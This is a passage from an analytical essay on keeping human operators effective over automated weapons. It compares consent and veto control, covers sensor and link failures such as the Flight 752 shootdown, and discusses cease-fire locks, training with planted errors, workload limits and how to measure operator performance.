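F ÷ H > (1 − e)a ÷ (ed).

With the figures from the first row, the right-hand side is about 3.2. The operator who more than doubled the number of errors is therefore still worth having if shooting at a friend is more than 3.2 times as bad as letting an enemy missile go. That is plausible if another weapon can still stop the missile, such as the last-resort gun that a destroyer in the Rev transcript used to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. If nothing else can stop the missile from hitting a crowded ship, H may equal or exceed F, and the same operator does more harm than good.

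### Consent or veto

Consent control protects people only if the operator notices what is wrong with the proposal. For *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while answering instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a conflict, either within the instruction or in how the aircraft's automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation was carrying out an instruction inappropriately.

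Veto control has a different weakness. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a planned system in which air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. A controller would have little evidence to justify intervening early, but after waiting for more might have too little time to act. An operator with a veto over a missile launch faces much the same problem with less time.

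The best direct comparison is too small to be conclusive. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, with one of four levels of software support. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action, an option the screen offered up to 30 seconds beforehand. Occasionally a target came off the strike plan, and the operator had to keep the drones from hitting it.

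People with the veto hit more cancelled targets than those at the two middle levels, but so did people who had the least help. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a fuller account of the experiment, and its summary emphasises that veto control destroyed more "friendly" targets. The difference between levels was far from significant (p = 0.878), and only three people used each level. The veto group also performed best on several other measures. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that veto control may be unsuitable where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, such as releasing a weapon, and more suitable for reconnaissance. The advice is sensible, but this experiment gives it little support.

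The choice between consent and veto control can be made by comparing what happens when the operator misses a prompt. If an operator overlooks 100 prompts to fire and 95 are correct, the system would lose 95 good shots under consent control or fire five bad ones under veto control. Veto control is then better unless a bad shot does more than 19 times as much harm as a lost one. In the earlier calculation for Patriot in 2003, however, only about 18 per cent of the alarms were real, so if the operator overlooked 100 of them, the system would lose about 18 good shots under consent control or fire about 82 bad ones under veto control.

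A battery should therefore use consent control when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles in the sky, and may need a veto when there are many missiles and few friendly aircraft. Crews also need to see which mode they are in. The officer whose order led to the firing on the F/A-18 apparently did not see this.

### When a sensor or a link fails

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, whose findings Janes (2020) summarises, the crew had misaligned their Tor-M1 missile system, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. They tried to report the aircraft to the coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the centre never received the message. The centre had cleared the flight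 for take-off four minutes earlier, so it might have recognised the mistake.

The crew were under a standing order not to fire unless the centre authorised it. The Iranian report, as quoted by World of Aviation, says that operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no command to fire "are not authorised to fire". By this account, Iran already had a safe default for a broken link, but only as a rule. The launcher could still fire without authorisation, and the crew fired two missiles. The Iranian government has an interest in blaming one crew, so its account is better evidence that the rule existed than that nothing else went wrong.

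A stronger default would be built into the weapon. When the link fails, the launcher could stay locked against anything moving at an aircraft's speed until two people at the site unlock it. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s for a similar reason, although an air-defence crew has much less time to enter a code.

The lock's drawback is that an enemy who can jam the link can also disarm the battery. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more human control, accepts that lost communications are the strongest case for autonomy, because a weapon that needs permission from elsewhere stops working without them. This is a good reason to limit what the lock covers. It could cover slow tracks and leave the crew free to defend themselves against very fast ones.

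The system also needs a default for sensor faults. If the IFF equipment fails its own test, the display should show "IFF unavailable", and the software should stop counting a missing reply as a sign of hostility. On *Gettysburg* this would have removed a misleading clue, if the self-test had detected the fault. A self-test can miss intermittent faults, so the system should also query aircraft it knows to be friendly and count the replies. In an exercise, trainers can cut the link or disable the IFF without warning and check whether the launcher and display respond correctly.

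### A cease-fire that reaches the launcher

The drone experiment also showed that a cancellation may not prevent a strike if it only informs the operator. When a target came off the strike plan, a red message appeared in the operator's chat window with an audio alert. Participants still destroyed eight cancelled targets. If each cancellation had also locked the weapon against that target, it would have prevented all eight strikes, whether or not anyone read the message.

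On military firing ranges, anyone who sees danger can usually call a cease-fire, whatever their rank. The same rule would suit a ship or a battery, because the first person to notice a mistake may be a junior sailor or the pilot under attack. On *Gettysburg*, nearly five minutes passed without a cease-fire order. The analogy is limited, however, because people on a range lose nothing by waiting.

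To work in combat, the call has to block the next launch directly, without going through a busy officer. It should also abort any interceptor already in flight if the weapon allows this, as Patriot does. In this section's opening example, the interceptor flies for 7 seconds, so an abort that takes 10 seconds would come too late. Lifting a cease-fire must never fire anything by itself, as it could under Patriot's standby arrangement.

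An enemy might imitate the cease-fire call, or a frightened crew member might make it during a real attack. The system can reduce the risk of imitation by accepting the call only from authenticated consoles and radios. To limit the harm from a panicked call, the cease-fire could cover one track or one sector and expire after, say, 20 seconds unless an officer renews it. Even 20 seconds would be too long against the fastest missiles, so the commander should decide beforehand whether the call applies to them.

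### A second person with separate data

Adding a second person made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's experiment. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. Two people watching the same wrong display have no separate evidence to offer each other. If two operators each miss 40 per cent of errors for unrelated reasons, 16 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same errors because they share the same data, 40 per cent do.

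The coordination centre in Tehran was well placed to check the battery's information because it knew about the take-off clearance and did not depend on the battery's misaligned equipment. This suggests that separate data could have saved the airliner, but one case cannot show how often such data would help. Trainers could test this by showing one operator in each pair a false track, giving the other a genuine flight plan, and comparing the results with those of pairs who share a screen.

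Letting more people stop an order catches more errors but also adds wrong rejections. Suppose that two operators each catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 10 per cent of correct outputs, independently of each other, and that either can stop the action. Together they catch 84 per cent of errors but reject 19 per cent of correct outputs. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, total error is about 19 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for one operator. The second person needs to bring better evidence, which can reduce both kinds of mistake, because a second check of the same screen may well increase total error.

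### Training with planted errors

Parasuraman and Manzey also say in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a fair reason not to rely on lectures, but experiments in which trainees experienced real machine failures had better results. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students on Manzey's life-support simulation, which also has an automatic alarm. They warned all the students that the alarm could fail, and for half of them it missed two of ten faults during training.

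When the alarm later missed a fault in the main session, 18.2 per cent of the students who had experienced failures overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only received the warning. By the next missed fault, the second group had nearly caught up (22.2 per cent overlooked it), presumably because they had now seen the alarm fail too. These percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students, but the first difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

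The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. When the machine gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In Manzey's other experiments, seeing wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, so a course has to include every kind of failure that matters. A Patriot crew would need to face, in training, a jet labelled as a missile, a real missile with no label, and a neighbouring battery that repeats the same false track.

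Airports plant fake threats in screeners' daily work as well as in training, using software that projects pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, and the planted images make threats more frequent and give screeners regular feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that many countries require the system, and that screeners who score too low have to retrain.

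An army could do the same with lists of proposed targets by adding some it knows to be wrong and removing them before anyone can act on them. It should not put a false missile on the screen of an air-defence battery that is ready to fire, because the crew might launch, or might dismiss the next real missile as a test. Such crews need to practise on simulators or with locked launchers.

Planting errors in training may also teach people to reject too many correct outputs, particularly if they already react strongly to a machine's mistakes. Bahner and colleagues' published results do not address this, so courses should include many correct outputs that look suspicious, and trainers should record how many of these the trainees reject.

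### Limits on workload

The drone experiment's clearest result is that people made more errors under a heavier workload. Each person completed a quiet session and a busy one, and the group destroyed one cancelled target in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones (p = 0.034). The busy session nominally gave each person three chances for error instead of two, but the error rate per chance still rose from about 4 per cent to 19 per cent.

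A system that acts unless vetoed needs more of the operator's attention than its designers may expect. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimated how many drones one person could supervise. Even when the drones acted by themselves unless vetoed, the estimate fell by 36 per cent once the model included delays caused by operators losing track of the situation and not realising that a drone needed attention. Mitchell and colleagues found that such delays made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in quiet sessions and 72 per cent in busy ones.

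Two participants coped with overload differently. One temporarily concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. These are only two people, but their results suggest that crews should practise choosing which tasks to drop before overload forces them to, and that software should be able to hold back low-priority prompts when too many are waiting.

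The European Union lets airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. This is a useful precedent for limiting how long officers review targets, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time. The 20-minute figure is therefore a guess. An army could set its own limit by planting wrong targets among those officers review throughout a shift and finding when they begin to miss more of them.

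### Refusing without a penalty

Where the law does not protect operators who make honest mistakes, commanders have to. They could promise not to punish anyone who refuses an order after making the checks that time allowed, even if the order turns out to have been correct. The promise should cover performance reports and postings as well as formal charges.

Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing and go around for another attempt. The Flight Safety Foundation nevertheless found that crews went around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, even though airline rules generally require it. Pilots mostly expect such landings to end well, and they usually do. A promise not to punish may therefore be necessary but not enough, because people who no longer fear refusing can still carry on out of habit.

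A commander can make the promise more credible by having crews practice refusing wrong orders in exercises, and by praising those who had good reasons for refusing an order that turned out to be correct. An inspector could check whether people believe the promise by comparing the later careers of operators who refused orders with those of similar operators who did not.

### What to measure

The simplest statistic is the override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that people stop or change. It is misleading because it counts good and bad overrides together. In the terms used earlier, it equals ed + (1 − e)a. The two invented crews below each handle 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

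| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs stopped, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Correct outputs stopped, out of 950 | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors remaining | 10 | 90 |

Crews A and B have identical override rates, but crew A removes four-fifths of the machine's errors while crew B nearly doubles them. A low override rate can mean either that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking. If commanders set a target for overrides, crews can meet it by rejecting orders at random.

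Armed forces should measure how often crews catch planted errors and how often they reject outputs known to be correct, and publish the two rates together. A crew judged only on its catch rate could score 100 per cent by refusing everything. The tests also need enough cases to estimate these rates precisely. A crew that catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 36 to 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent.

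The third measure is time to halt, which runs from when the contrary evidence appears until the launcher can no longer fire. It includes delays from the people, the radio and the hardware. The time that nine crews in ten can beat should be compared with the time budget, because an average would hide dangerously slow halts. Crews should not know which exercise contains the error, because almost anyone can react quickly when expecting it.

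### Hesitation under mass attack

Every safeguard described above can slow the response, and in a heavy missile attack that delay can lead to deaths. If twenty missiles arrived together, an operator would have about 2 seconds for each, even in the slow example with 43 seconds for judgement. An operator who wrongly rejects one correct order in ten would let through about ten of every 100 missiles that the system could have engaged. Hawley, who documented the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode extensively, agrees that a saturation attack clearly requires a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little can be overwhelmed because they don't give it enough freedom to act.

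This objection is right about the attack it describes, in which nearly all the tracks are missiles and there is no time to examine them. The commander should then switch from individual approval to automatic fire within limits set beforehand, and keep a way of stopping it. But the objection does not justify automatic fire on a night with one or two missiles and dozens of returning jets. It applies even less to a planned strike against a building, where waiting an hour for a new photograph seldom exposes anyone to a missile.

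A crew faces a difficult decision when it expects a mass attack that has not begun. Hours before the Ukrainian airliner took off, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation, but no American missiles came. A commander who switches to automatic fire on a warning alone exposes aircraft to the full risk before the switch brings any benefit. The switch should therefore depend on what several radars detect, such as a certain number of tracks above a set speed.

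Commanders can also make automatic fire less dangerous by clearing other aircraft out of the zone first. Iran had not closed its airspace to airliners that morning.
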